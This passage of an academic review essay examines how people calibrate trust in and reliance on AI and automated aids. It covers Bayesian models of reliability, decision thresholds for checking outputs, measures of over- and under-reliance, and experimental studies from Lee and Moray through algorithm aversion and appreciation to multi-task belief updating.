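Here $r$ is the stated reliability, $m$ is the number of correct outputs among the $n$ the person has seen, and $w$ is the number of observations the statement counts for. A uniform prior gives the same estimate as a stated reliability of 50% with a weight of 2. If a website claims 95% accuracy, the shopkeeper gives the claim a weight of 20, and eight of the ten answers she checks are correct, she should estimate 90%. With a weight of 2, she should estimate about 83%. The formula doesn't determine a reasonable weight, which depends on who made the claim and how they tested it. Experiments are needed to show whether people revise their beliefs in this way.

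All these figures hold only if future questions resemble the ones she has checked. If her ten questions were all about ordinary deductions, which the assistant gets right 96% of the time, it would probably answer all ten correctly, but that would be little evidence of its accuracy on questions about sales abroad. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about formal tests, which support trust only if the test cases match those the user will meet.

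The model also assumes that her checks are perfect. If she noticed only half of all errors, ten answers in which she found nothing wrong would let her be 95% sure only that the assistant's accuracy is above 52%, instead of 76%. People who check by asking whether an answer sounds right may notice even fewer errors.

### When skipping a check is a mistake

A belief about reliability does harm only if it leads to a bad decision. Suppose that checking an output costs $c$ and always catches an error, while an error that gets through costs $L$. Someone who believes that the output is right with probability $p$ expects to lose $(1-p)L$ by not checking it. They should skip the check when

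$$(1-p)L<c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p>1-\frac{c}{L}$$

The shopkeeper might also have a program that reads her receipts and enters the amounts. Checking an entry takes 2 minutes and fixing a wrong one later takes 50, so she should skip the check if the program is right more than 96% of the time. She believes it is right 98% of the time, so she expects errors to take an average of 1 minute per receipt, and she stops checking. In fact it is right 90% of the time, and errors take an average of 5 minutes per receipt. Skipping the 2-minute check therefore loses her an average of 3 minutes per receipt, or 50 hours over 1,000 receipts.

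Her mistake matters because her belief and the truth lie on opposite sides of 96%. If she had believed the program was 95% reliable, she would still have overestimated it but would have checked every entry. If a wrong entry took only 15 minutes to sort out, skipping the checks would be right whether the program was 90% or 98% reliable, so her mistaken belief would do her no harm.

Under the Beta-binomial model, her own record would justify skipping the check on the next receipt after 24 correct entries in a row, when the probability that the next entry is right rises above 96%. If she considers only that receipt, 24 is enough because only the average loss matters. To be 95% sure that the program's accuracy is above 96%, she needs 73 correct entries in a row. But a check also gives her information she can use for later receipts, which is a reason to keep checking for longer.

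Real checks can be more or less thorough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance that an existing error remains unfound falls exponentially with time. In one example, an error in a draft takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it is missed. Checking is then worth the time only if the AI gets more than about 0.85% of drafts wrong. Above this threshold, someone with accurate beliefs spends less time checking a better AI, so they let through errors at the same rate of 0.85% however good the AI is. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI's error rate is no higher than the threshold would take 352 drafts without an error.

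In this model, a person loses more time by trusting the AI too much than by trusting it too little. Suppose the AI gets more than 8.5% of drafts wrong. Someone who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per draft at first, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once we count the errors that escape checking. Someone who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes. This is because each halving of the believed error rate cuts checking by the same number of minutes but doubles the number of escaped errors.

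Lijo tested the prediction on an AI model that reviewed drafts written by another AI, so the result isn't direct evidence about people. When the reviewer's instructions stated an error rate one-tenth of the true rate, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each draft, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. The reviewer also tended to check everything or nothing, whereas the theory predicts a gradual change.

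### Whose costs count

Unlike the shopkeeper, employees often don't bear the full consequences of their errors. Suppose an employee enters the receipts and knows that the program is right 90% of the time. When an entry is wrong, the employee loses 10 minutes and the business loses 50. Checking an entry takes 2 minutes, while skipping the check loses the employee only 1 minute on average. The employee therefore skips it, even though the business loses 5 minutes on average. The employee's trust in the program matches the evidence, but the employee still relies on it more than is best for the business.

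*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a general model of a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. It measures the outcome by its value to the institution. Workers who are good at spotting errors become more valuable with AI. Those who are bad at it may delegate too much and check too little, which makes them less valuable, even though they are acting rationally from their own point of view. A tiny difference in skill can move a worker from one pattern to the other, because the worker usually does best by delegating either everything or nothing. Workers who also overestimate the AI delegate even more.

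People can also accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are because doing so saves effort. In the model of *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people accept an AI's advice whenever its chance of being right exceeds their own minus an allowance for the effort of solving the problem. Someone who would be right 85% of the time may therefore accept advice that is right 80% of the time. The paper calls this overreliance, which is fair if somebody else suffers from the extra errors. But if the errors affect only the person who saves the effort, and they have weighed the two correctly, they are relying on the AI as much as they should.

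### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

So far the user has treated every output alike. But users who can see the AI's recommendation next to their own answer must decide which to follow in each case, and they can err by following the AI too often or in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide a way to separate these errors in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

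They define a person's **reliance level** as how often the person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. They then compare the person's score with two scores that a rational decision-maker could achieve. The **rational baseline** is the higher of the expected scores from always following the AI and always following the human. The **rational benchmark** is the expected score of someone who uses all the information visible in each case to choose between the two recommendations. This ideal decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one, and people over-rely if theirs is higher and under-rely if it is lower.

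Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 70 and the user on 30, but the user has no way to tell which. Her best policy is to follow the AI every time, which gives 70 right answers. If she instead follows it on 80 questions chosen at random, she gets 56 of those right, plus 6 of the 20 on which she keeps her own answer, for 62 in total. She accepts 24 wrong outputs and rejects 14 right ones.

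The user under-relies on the AI, since she should have followed it every time. In many studies she would count as over-relying on it, because most of her errors are acceptances of wrong output. Advice to be more sceptical would make her results worse, because if she followed the AI in only 50 cases, she would get just 50 right.

Now suppose the questions fall into two topics. The AI is right on 54 of the 60 questions about deductions but only 16 of the 40 about exports. A rational decision-maker would follow the AI on deductions and the user on exports, and get 54 + 24 = 78 right. The user still follows the AI in 80 cases chosen at random.

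| | Nothing tells the cases apart | The topic tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Rational benchmark | 70 | 78 |
| Appropriate reliance level | 100% | 60% |
| Best possible score at a reliance level of 80% | 62 | 74 |
| User's score | 62 | 62 |
| Reliance loss, in answers | 8 | 4 |
| Discrimination loss, in answers | 0 | 12 |

The **reliance loss** is what she loses by following the AI too often or too rarely, even if she picks the best cases for it. The **discrimination loss** is what she loses by picking the wrong cases. Her behaviour and score are the same in both columns, but she under-relies in one and over-relies in the other because the topic gives her information she ignores. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline. This gives 0.5 and 1.5 in the right-hand column, but the division is impossible in the left-hand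 column because the gap is zero.

The distinction matters for real data. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. Participants relied on the AI more than the benchmark level, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this reduced their performance far less than following the AI on the wrong questions did. Telling them to trust it less would therefore have helped only slightly. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have scored higher in every condition by always following it.

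These figures depend on how one estimates the benchmark. When every case is different, as with hotel reviews, nobody can observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper bound, which assumes a rational person could have foreseen the observed results. This probably exaggerates the discrimination loss, although they report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

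The framework's rational decision-maker also knows the true accuracies of the human and the AI, which real users may not. Suppose a user has seen only five earlier disagreements, and the AI was right in two of them. An AI that is right in 70% of disagreements would produce this record about 13% of the time. Starting from a uniform prior, the user should estimate a 3/7 chance that the AI is right in the next disagreement, and keep her own answer. If she does this in all 100 cases, she gets 30 right instead of 70. By the benchmark she under-relies severely, yet she trusts the AI as much as her evidence supports. The framework measures what a person loses compared with someone who is fully informed, so it cannot by itself show that their trust was unwarranted.

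### Why unwarranted trust can last

Experience may fail to correct unwarranted trust because, as described earlier, people who trust a system check it less and so see less of the evidence against it. The shopkeeper who thinks her receipt program is right 98% of the time never checks enough entries to learn that it is right only 90% of the time. If she had believed 90% when the truth was 98%, she would have checked every entry and soon discovered her mistake, unless she stopped using the program.

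Occasional checks correct her estimate slowly. Suppose she holds her belief as firmly as if she had seen 98 correct entries out of 100. If 90% of the entries she checks are correct, she would need about 33 checks before her estimate fell to 96% and she started checking everything. If she checks one receipt in 20, this takes about 670 receipts. She will learn of some errors without checking, for example from a letter from the tax office, but often only months later.

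*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates this loop with 400 agents over 100 rounds. In each round, an agent solves a task alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or verifies it. Agents usually choose the option that looks best given their beliefs, their abilities and the costs. Verifying reveals whether the answer was right, partly right or wrong. Accepting an answer unchecked changes an agent's beliefs less than verifying does, and tends to make the answer look better than it was.

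The loop alone had a small effect. Biswas measures trust as the score an agent expects from the AI, from 0 to 1. Trust in a poor AI ended at 0.534 when agents did not observe its quality through verification, and at 0.497 when they did. The gap is probably small because these agents learn something about the AI's quality even from unchecked use. It might be larger in real settings where errors stay hidden.

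In Biswas's model, checking of an AI's answers collapsed only when agents could see what their neighbours were doing. Unchecked use became more attractive to an agent when more of its neighbours had used the AI unchecked in the previous round. As this influence grew from zero to its maximum, the share of tasks on which agents verified the answer fell from 29% to 0.2%, and the model's index of how much wrong output they accepted rose from 0.30 to 0.52. When agents shared only their experiences of the AI, their opinions became more alike, but the average opinion hardly changed. Showing agents that their neighbours did verify could restore checking completely if it influenced them strongly enough, while making checks easier raised verification only from 4% to 12%.

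Biswas did not fit the model to data, so it shows only what would follow from its assumptions. Its most important assumption is that seeing others skip checks makes skipping more attractive in itself, without directly changing what an agent believes about the AI. The collapse is therefore better evidence that over-reliance could spread by imitation than that unwarranted trust does. People in an office where nobody checks the AI's work might still privately doubt it.

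The assumption that trust reduces checking may also be wrong. According to *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), earlier research had not directly tested it in everyday chatbot use, where people rephrase questions and combine parts of several answers instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. In that setting, checking may be a routine that has little to do with trust. If the shopkeeper looks up every tenth answer out of habit, she will keep collecting evidence about the assistant's reliability however much she trusts it.

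Game theorists have defined trust as reduced monitoring. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) simulates populations that play repeated games in which finding out what a partner did reduces a player's payoff. Strategies that limit this loss by not always monitoring a partner evolve in a wide range of games and promote cooperation. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) presents an earlier model and suggests that people will trust intelligent machines in this sense even more than they trust each other, because machines are likely to be harder to check. These results explain why checking less can be beneficial, but they concern partners who may be tempted to cheat. An automated tax assistant gains nothing by misreading a rule, and monitoring it may not make its errors rarer.

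### Trusting a source one cannot check

Many users can't check an AI system's answers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, addresses this case. It accepts that people may depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia without being able to verify what they learn. For such trust to be appropriate, the source must be "suitably reliable" and the trust must be "suitably sensitive to this reliability".

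This standard combines the two from the start of the section. The shopkeeper who chose a reliable assistant for its logo fails it because she would have trusted a bad assistant just as much. The accountant also fails it after the update, through no fault of their own, because the assistant is no longer reliable. The constitution presents the standard as an aim that the models should help achieve, and gives no evidence that users' trust in AI currently meets it. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a commercial interest in people finding it acceptable to depend on them.

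Someone who cannot check the answers may still be able to meet the standard. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* allows that people can gain warranted trust through an expert's opinion of a system or through tests that others have run. The strength of such testimony as evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the system were good than if it were bad. Suppose the shopkeeper thinks an assistant is as likely to be good as bad, and a reviewer approves 90% of good assistants but only 10% of bad ones. The reviewer's approval should raise her confidence that the assistant is good from 50% to 90%. A friend who recommends everything gives her no evidence, and ten articles that repeat the same press release should count as one source.

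A user's trust is sensitive to an assistant's reliability only if it would fall when the assistant got worse. For that to happen, somebody has to keep testing the assistant, notice the decline and announce it, and the news has to reach the user. If testers catch nine declines out of ten and half of users hear about each one caught, the average user's trust will respond to only 45% of declines. Doctors and encyclopedias are checked by institutions that have had a long time to develop, such as licensing bodies, publishers and critics. An AI system may change several times a year, so a test of last year's version may no longer apply.

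A user can therefore meet the standard without checking anything herself, but only if others do the checking and she has some reason to listen to them rather than to someone else. She still has to decide whom to trust, as *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges when it treats the choice of a trustworthy expert as a matter of trust between people. But judging the checkers may be easier than judging the system's answers. The shopkeeper can't judge an export rule, but she can find out whether a reviewer takes money from the company, tested questions like hers, and has ever given a product a bad report.

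### When unwarranted trust becomes over-reliance

The receipt program shows how unwarranted trust and over-reliance can occur separately. Checking an entry is worthwhile if the program is right less than 96% of the time.

| Evidence | Belief | Actual reliability | What she does | Unwarranted trust? | Over-reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 correct | 98% | 97% | Skips checks | Yes | No |
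| 10 of 10 correct | 98% | 90% | Skips checks | Yes | Yes |
| 300 of 300 correct, then an update she hasn't heard of | 99% | 90% | Skips checks | No | Yes |
| 10 of 10 correct | 95% | 80% | Checks everything | Yes, slightly | No |

Some definitions of overreliance make it hard to ask how it is connected to misaligned trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behaviour, but also report that definitions in several fields agree that it is usually unintentional and arises from misaligned trust or expectations. If misaligned trust is part of the definition, it is trivially true that overreliance comes from it. The definition would also exclude an employee who knows a program's accuracy and deliberately skips checks that the business needs.

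To show that unwarranted trust has led to over-reliance, a researcher needs to know what the person believed about the system's accuracy and what evidence they had. The researcher also needs to know how reliable the system was on the same kind of task, what the alternatives and checks would have required, and what harm errors would have caused. A count of accepted wrong outputs does not provide most of this information. The researcher must also show that the belief caused the behaviour.

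Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave business consultants an AI model for a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. These consultants finished sooner than those without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much. But people who knew exactly how often it was wrong might also have checked little if errors had few consequences for them, and the published data can't separate these explanations. Lijo suggests telling participants the model's true error rate on the task, or varying the stakes. If people who learn the error rate check more and do better overall than those who don't, mistaken beliefs were at least part of the cause. If they still skip worthwhile checks, something else must be the cause, such as habit, what their colleagues do, or the fact that someone else bears the consequences of errors.

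## Experiments with machines whose reliability is fixed

Researchers who set how often a machine fails can show that its errors cause changes in trust or use.

### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

John Lee and Neville Moray ran some of the first experiments of this kind in the early 1990s. Participants operated a simulated pasteurisation plant, and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. In the 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray introduced faults and asked participants to rate their trust throughout. Trust fell gradually after a fault and later gradually recovered. A participant's trust at any point depended on their earlier trust, how well the plant had been performing and whether there had been faults.

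The operators' reactions to faults led Lee and Moray to suggest that people also consider how well they could do the job themselves. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tracks operators' trust, self-confidence and use of the automatic controllers in four experiments with the plant. In a 1994 article with the same title, Lee and Moray conclude that operators generally use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence is higher.

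The rule is only approximate, and the statistical model behind it has two more terms:

$$U_t=\varphi\,U_{t-1}+\beta\,(T_t-S_t)+b+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $U_t$ is how much the operator uses automatic control in period $t$, $T_t$ is trust, $S_t$ is self-confidence and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. The first term represents inertia, people's tendency to stay with the method they are already using. The term $b$ is a personal bias towards automatic or manual control, so two operators with the same trust and self-confidence may still behave differently.

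If the rule is right, people who judge a machine accurately can still rely on it too little because they overestimate their own ability. The rule leaves out the effort of manual work and the consequences of errors, which a rational operator would take into account.

Muir and Moray ran two experiments with a similar plant. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to the component's other functions, but not to independent components. This pattern seems sensible, because functions of the same component are more likely to share a defect.

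Operators also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. This supports the assumption, discussed in the previous section, that trust reduces checking. But these operators were watching one machine continuously, whereas a chatbot user has to decide whether to look something up.

### Which errors reduce trust most

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) measured people's trust in an automated aid after each of its recommendations. Seventy-five people looked at a series of images and then, in 40 trials, had to pick out the ones they had seen. In each trial they gave an answer, received the aid's recommendation, and gave a final answer. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found the same asymmetry when people managed faults in a simulated control task. Failures also had a stronger effect than correct recommendations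 on how carefully participants checked the aid.

A rational person would show this asymmetry too, so it is not by itself evidence of bias. Suppose someone has seen an aid get 9 out of 10 answers right. Under the Beta-binomial model described earlier, with a uniform prior, they should give the next answer an 83.3% chance of being right. One more success should raise this to 84.6%, while a failure should lower it to 76.9%. The failure should therefore have five times the effect of the success, because it is more surprising.

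Other changes in trust in the image experiment are harder to justify. A failure reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, although the aid's recommendation was just as bad either way. A success increased trust more when the participant's own first answer had been wrong. The aid was more useful in that case, but its success wasn't necessarily stronger evidence of accuracy.

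*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when the higher trust was unwarranted. Knowing why a machine errs helps people only if it tells them how often or when it errs, because an explanation that merely makes errors seem understandable can also raise trust in a bad aid.

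An aid's errors on easy tasks are especially damaging to trust. In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people search for targets with an imperfect aid. For some participants, the aid failed only on trials that people also found difficult. For others, it failed on easy trials too or, in the first of two experiments, only on easy trials. Participants who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall.

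Their reasoning would be sound if the aid were a person, since a student who can't add two numbers probably can't solve equations either. But the tasks that are hard for people aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for machines, so a machine's error on a task that people find easy may be weak evidence of how it will do on one they find hard.

A machine that detects danger can miss a real threat or raise a false alarm. In the experiments by Madhavan and colleagues, both kinds of error had similar effects. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) compared them in a simulated task in which 68 people had to keep drones from colliding. People lost a similar amount of trust in aids prone to misses and aids prone to false alarms when the errors were equally noticeable. Outside the laboratory, the two kinds of error are often not equally noticeable,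 because a false alarm interrupts people at once, but they may never find out about a miss that does no harm.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined how people choose between a machine's judgement and a person's. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer. They used information from past business students' applications to forecast each student's percentile rank in the class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

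Some participants first saw the model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results. Others made their own forecasts and saw the results, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. Participants who saw their own errors were not significantly less willing to bet on themselves.

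Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance to use a superior algorithm **algorithm aversion**. They found it again when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. It also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. But in one of the two airline studies, the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded the few people who had seen themselves beat the model.

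Participants abandoned the model, but figures from the first study suggest this was not because its errors made them underestimate it. After choosing, participants estimated how often each method came within 5 percentiles of the truth. The actual frequency can be worked out from the bonuses each method would have earned, which averaged $1.78 and $1.38 for ten forecasts.

| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
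|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own results | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| **Actual accuracy** | **18%** | **14%** |

Everyone overestimated the model, but people who had seen its results overestimated it less. Seeing the results made their beliefs about the model more accurate but led them to make worse choices. People who had seen only the model's results learned about its errors but kept overestimating themselves, so they thought they were the better forecasters. This fits Lee and Moray's rule, and it shows why calibrated trust in a machine isn't enough for good choices if a person's self-confidence is badly calibrated.

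The choices of people who had seen both sets of results are harder to explain. On average they estimated the model's advantage at 5 points, close to the true 4, but they were still less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its results. Some difference makes sense, because the control group believed the advantage was 10 points. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that differences in confidence didn't account for the whole effect. Most people who were equally confident in the model and themselves bet on themselves, especially if they had seen the model perform.

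Participants may have expected their own forecasts to improve but not the model's. They rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This would be a reason to forgive a person's error more readily than a machine's, but only if practice helped. In these studies, it did not bring the human forecasters close to the model's performance.

Another of the studies supports the idea that self-confidence matters. When Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, people chose the model less often. They also became more confident in their own forecasts, while their confidence in the model hardly changed.

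Algorithm aversion is also less extreme than it sounds. In the larger airline study, with 1,036 participants, many people thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, compared with 55% if they had. Betting on oneself was also a cheap mistake, costing an average of 40 cents in the first study, and some participants may have found that a fair price for having their own forecasts count.

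### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, when the true weight was 164. The researchers told some participants that the advice was the average of other people's guesses and told others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses.

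They measured the effect of the advice by the **weight on advice**, which is how far people moved from their first answer towards the advice:

$$\mathrm{WOA}=\frac{\text{second answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{advice}-\text{first answer}}$$

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163, and changes the guess to 153 has moved halfway toward the advice, so the weight on advice is 50%. The average weight on advice was 45% when people thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The results were similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and whom a stranger would find attractive (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues call this preference **algorithm appreciation**. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human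 advice.

People who prefer an algorithm's advice may still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates. Participants would have done best by roughly averaging their own guess with the single person's but adopting the algorithm's estimate outright. On average, they moved only 24% of the way towards the person's advice and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they under-relied on the algorithm by a wider margin even though they gave it more weight.

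### Why the two sets of results differ

The most important difference between the two sets of experiments is that Logg's participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was, whereas Dietvorst's became less likely to choose the model after seeing it err. Logg and colleagues point out that before that, Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or were about equally divided. The two papers' results are therefore consistent for people who have not seen an algorithm perform.

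Another difference is that Logg's main experiments compared an algorithm's advice with advice from other people, while most of Dietvorst's asked people to choose between an algorithm and themselves. Logg and colleagues tested whether this difference matters with 403 people, using Dietvorst's airline task but giving no feedback. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases but more confident in themselves than in the other participant, so this result also fits Lee and Moray's rule.

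The two papers also measured different behaviour. Dietvorst's participants had to use either the model or the human forecasts, while most of Logg's could move part of the way towards the advice. Someone with slightly more confidence in their own judgement than in the model would reject it completely in Dietvorst's design, but might still move 40% of the way towards its advice in Logg's.

*In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided when offered a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others didn't.

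Professional experience can also reduce the use of advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same estimation and forecasting questions to 70 people who worked in American national security and to 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. This is limited evidence that ignoring algorithms makes experts less accurate, because it rests on only three forecasts. In one of them, the advised probability was 12% for an event that then happened.

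### Following a robot that had already failed

Seeing a machine fail doesn't always make people stop following it. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide each of 26 people to a meeting room. For half of them, it did this badly. While each participant was in the room, a fire alarm sounded and artificial smoke filled the hallway. All 26 followed the robot's directions to an unfamiliar exit, although they could have left the way they came in.

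In small follow-up experiments, the robot failed more obviously. Even when it pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, most people didn't leave the way they had entered. In earlier evacuations that Robinette's group ran on a computer screen, people were less willing to use a robot after it had failed.

People may have behaved differently in the building because they had little time to think, or because they assumed that somebody had programmed the robot for emergencies even if it was bad at finding meeting rooms. They may also have believed that researchers wouldn't let a robot lead them into danger. In that case they were trusting the researchers, with good reason. The experiment shows that people can continue to rely on a machine after seeing it fail, but it can't show how much the participants trusted the machine itself.

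### Does trust keep up with reliability?

In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) had people decide whether to close a school because of snow. The correct decision was to close it if at least 6 inches fell. An automated forecast led to the correct decision either 70% or 90% of the time, and some participants also saw the raw data behind it. The forecast's errors came from the unpredictability of the weather in the first experiment (208 participants) and from faulty calculations in the second (163 participants).

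An error in this task is a forecast that leads to the wrong decision. If the system predicts 4 inches of snow and 6 fall, the school stays open when it should close. If it predicts 3 inches and 5 fall, it is wrong by the same amount, but staying open is still the right decision. A system's reliability therefore depends on what people use it for, as well as on how close its predictions are.

Participants reported high trust in the forecasts at both levels of reliability. The more reliable forecasts raised trust, reliance and decision accuracy, but people still tended to rely on them too little. Short cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which found that greater reliability had about twice as large an effect on trust as on reliance.

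*Leaving money on the table* found a similar pattern among 127 people who used a diagnostic aid to detect signals. Their performance fell furthest below the best achievable level when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The shortfall can grow with the aid's reliability if people don't follow better aids more often. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time alone and follows any aid on a random 60% of trials. With an aid that is right 70% of the time, they will be right 68% of the time, 2 points less than if they always followed it. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, they will be right 80% of the time, which is 10 points less.

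The order in which people see good and bad performance also affects their trust. In experiments by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, an automated aid helped people identify the dominant colour in a display, and its reliability changed over 300 trials. When reliability started high and fell, trust fell as well. When it started at 50% and rose, trust still fell. In a second experiment, reliability started at 70%, and trust increased as the aid improved. Trust can recover after occasional faults, as it did in Lee and Moray's plant, but a long run of poor performance seems harder to overcome.

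People can also detect differences in reliability without knowing how reliable a machine actually is. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) assesses this sensitivity separately from calibration. The study varies how much people see of a decision aid and how noticeable its errors are.

In Dietvorst's larger airline study, participants who had seen both methods expected the model to rank about 16 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank about 9. The actual figures were 6 and 2, so participants were right that the model was better but greatly overestimated both its performance and their own.

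A small change in reliability is hard to notice even for someone who pays perfect attention. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people used aids that started at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Suppose someone using an aid that started at 90% becomes suspicious if it makes four or more errors in 20 trials. This rule detects a drop to 80% reliability 59% of the time, and raises a false alarm 13% of the time when reliability hasn't changed. With 100 trials and a threshold of 15 errors, the figures improve to 92% and 7%. When people fail to notice a decline within 20 trials, the reason may therefore be that they have too little evidence, rather than that they trust the aid too much.

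### What simulated tasks with quick feedback cannot show

In many of these experiments, participants learned immediately whether the machine was right. Dietvorst's participants, for example, saw each student's true ranking right after the forecast. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing, as with the shopkeeper's tax return. The experiments show how people respond to evidence of errors, but much less about whether people would look for that evidence when finding it took time and effort.

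Laboratory machines also have to fail often. If a machine is right 99% of the time, 67% of participants in a 40-trial experiment will never see an error, so the experiment would show little about how people react to errors. This is a practical reason to study machines that are right 70% or 90% of the time. But participants who see an error every few minutes are a poor guide to how people react after months with a nearly perfect system, because those people may have stopped watching for errors.

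The tasks are also more uniform than most real work. A snowfall forecast is a single number with a clear right answer, so a participant can learn how reliable the system is by counting its errors. A chatbot may answer a tax question and write a letter in the same conversation, so a user who counts its errors must also decide which ones are relevant to the next request. Researchers need different experiments to study how people learn about such a system.

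Finally, most participants had only a few dollars at stake and did not have to justify their decisions to anyone. A doctor may have to defend a decision in court, whether they followed a diagnostic program or overruled it. Fear of blame could make the doctor rely on the program more or less than a participant with the same beliefs about its accuracy.

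## Experiments on how people learn an AI system's accuracy

An AI assistant may be much better at correcting essays than at identifying birds in photographs, so a user who has seen it do only one of these tasks has to guess how well it will do the other. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracked what people believed about one assistant while it helped them with three tasks.

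The 240 participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. They did ten rounds of each task in random order, for a total of 7,200 rounds. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that it was right in 30% of the grammar rounds, 60% of the travel rounds and 90% of the picture rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's, and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time. They also rated their confidence in their own ability.

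### Carry-over from one task to the next

For every 10 points higher a participant's belief was at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next task was 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. Because the tasks are unrelated, Biswas and colleagues use no carry-over as the rational benchmark, and they conclude that people anchor on past impressions.

That benchmark is too strict. An assistant's skills at different tasks may have a common cause, such as the size of the underlying model or the care its developers took. Suppose someone thinks that assistants are right a share $\mu$ of the time on average, that accuracy varies equally on both tasks, and that accuracy on one has a correlation of $\rho$ with accuracy on the other. If they finish the first task with a belief of $b$, a good estimate for the second is

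$$\mu+\rho\,(b-\mu)$$

If accuracy averages 70% and has a correlation of 0.3 between the two tasks, someone who ends the first task with an estimate of 90% should start the second at 76%, and someone who ends at 40% should start at 61%. A person who expects that correlation should therefore carry over 3 points of every 10-point difference in their first estimate. Participants were not told what correlation to expect, so their generalising from the first task to the second does not show that they generalised too much.

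Some of the carry-over may reflect people's general trust in automation rather than their experience. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust started each task with beliefs about 8 points higher. Such people would hold high beliefs at the end of one task and the start of the next even if they had learned nothing. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points per 10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This comparison probably underestimates the carry-over, because someone who starts the second task unusually high tends to finish it high too, which can hide real carry-over when each person changes task only twice.

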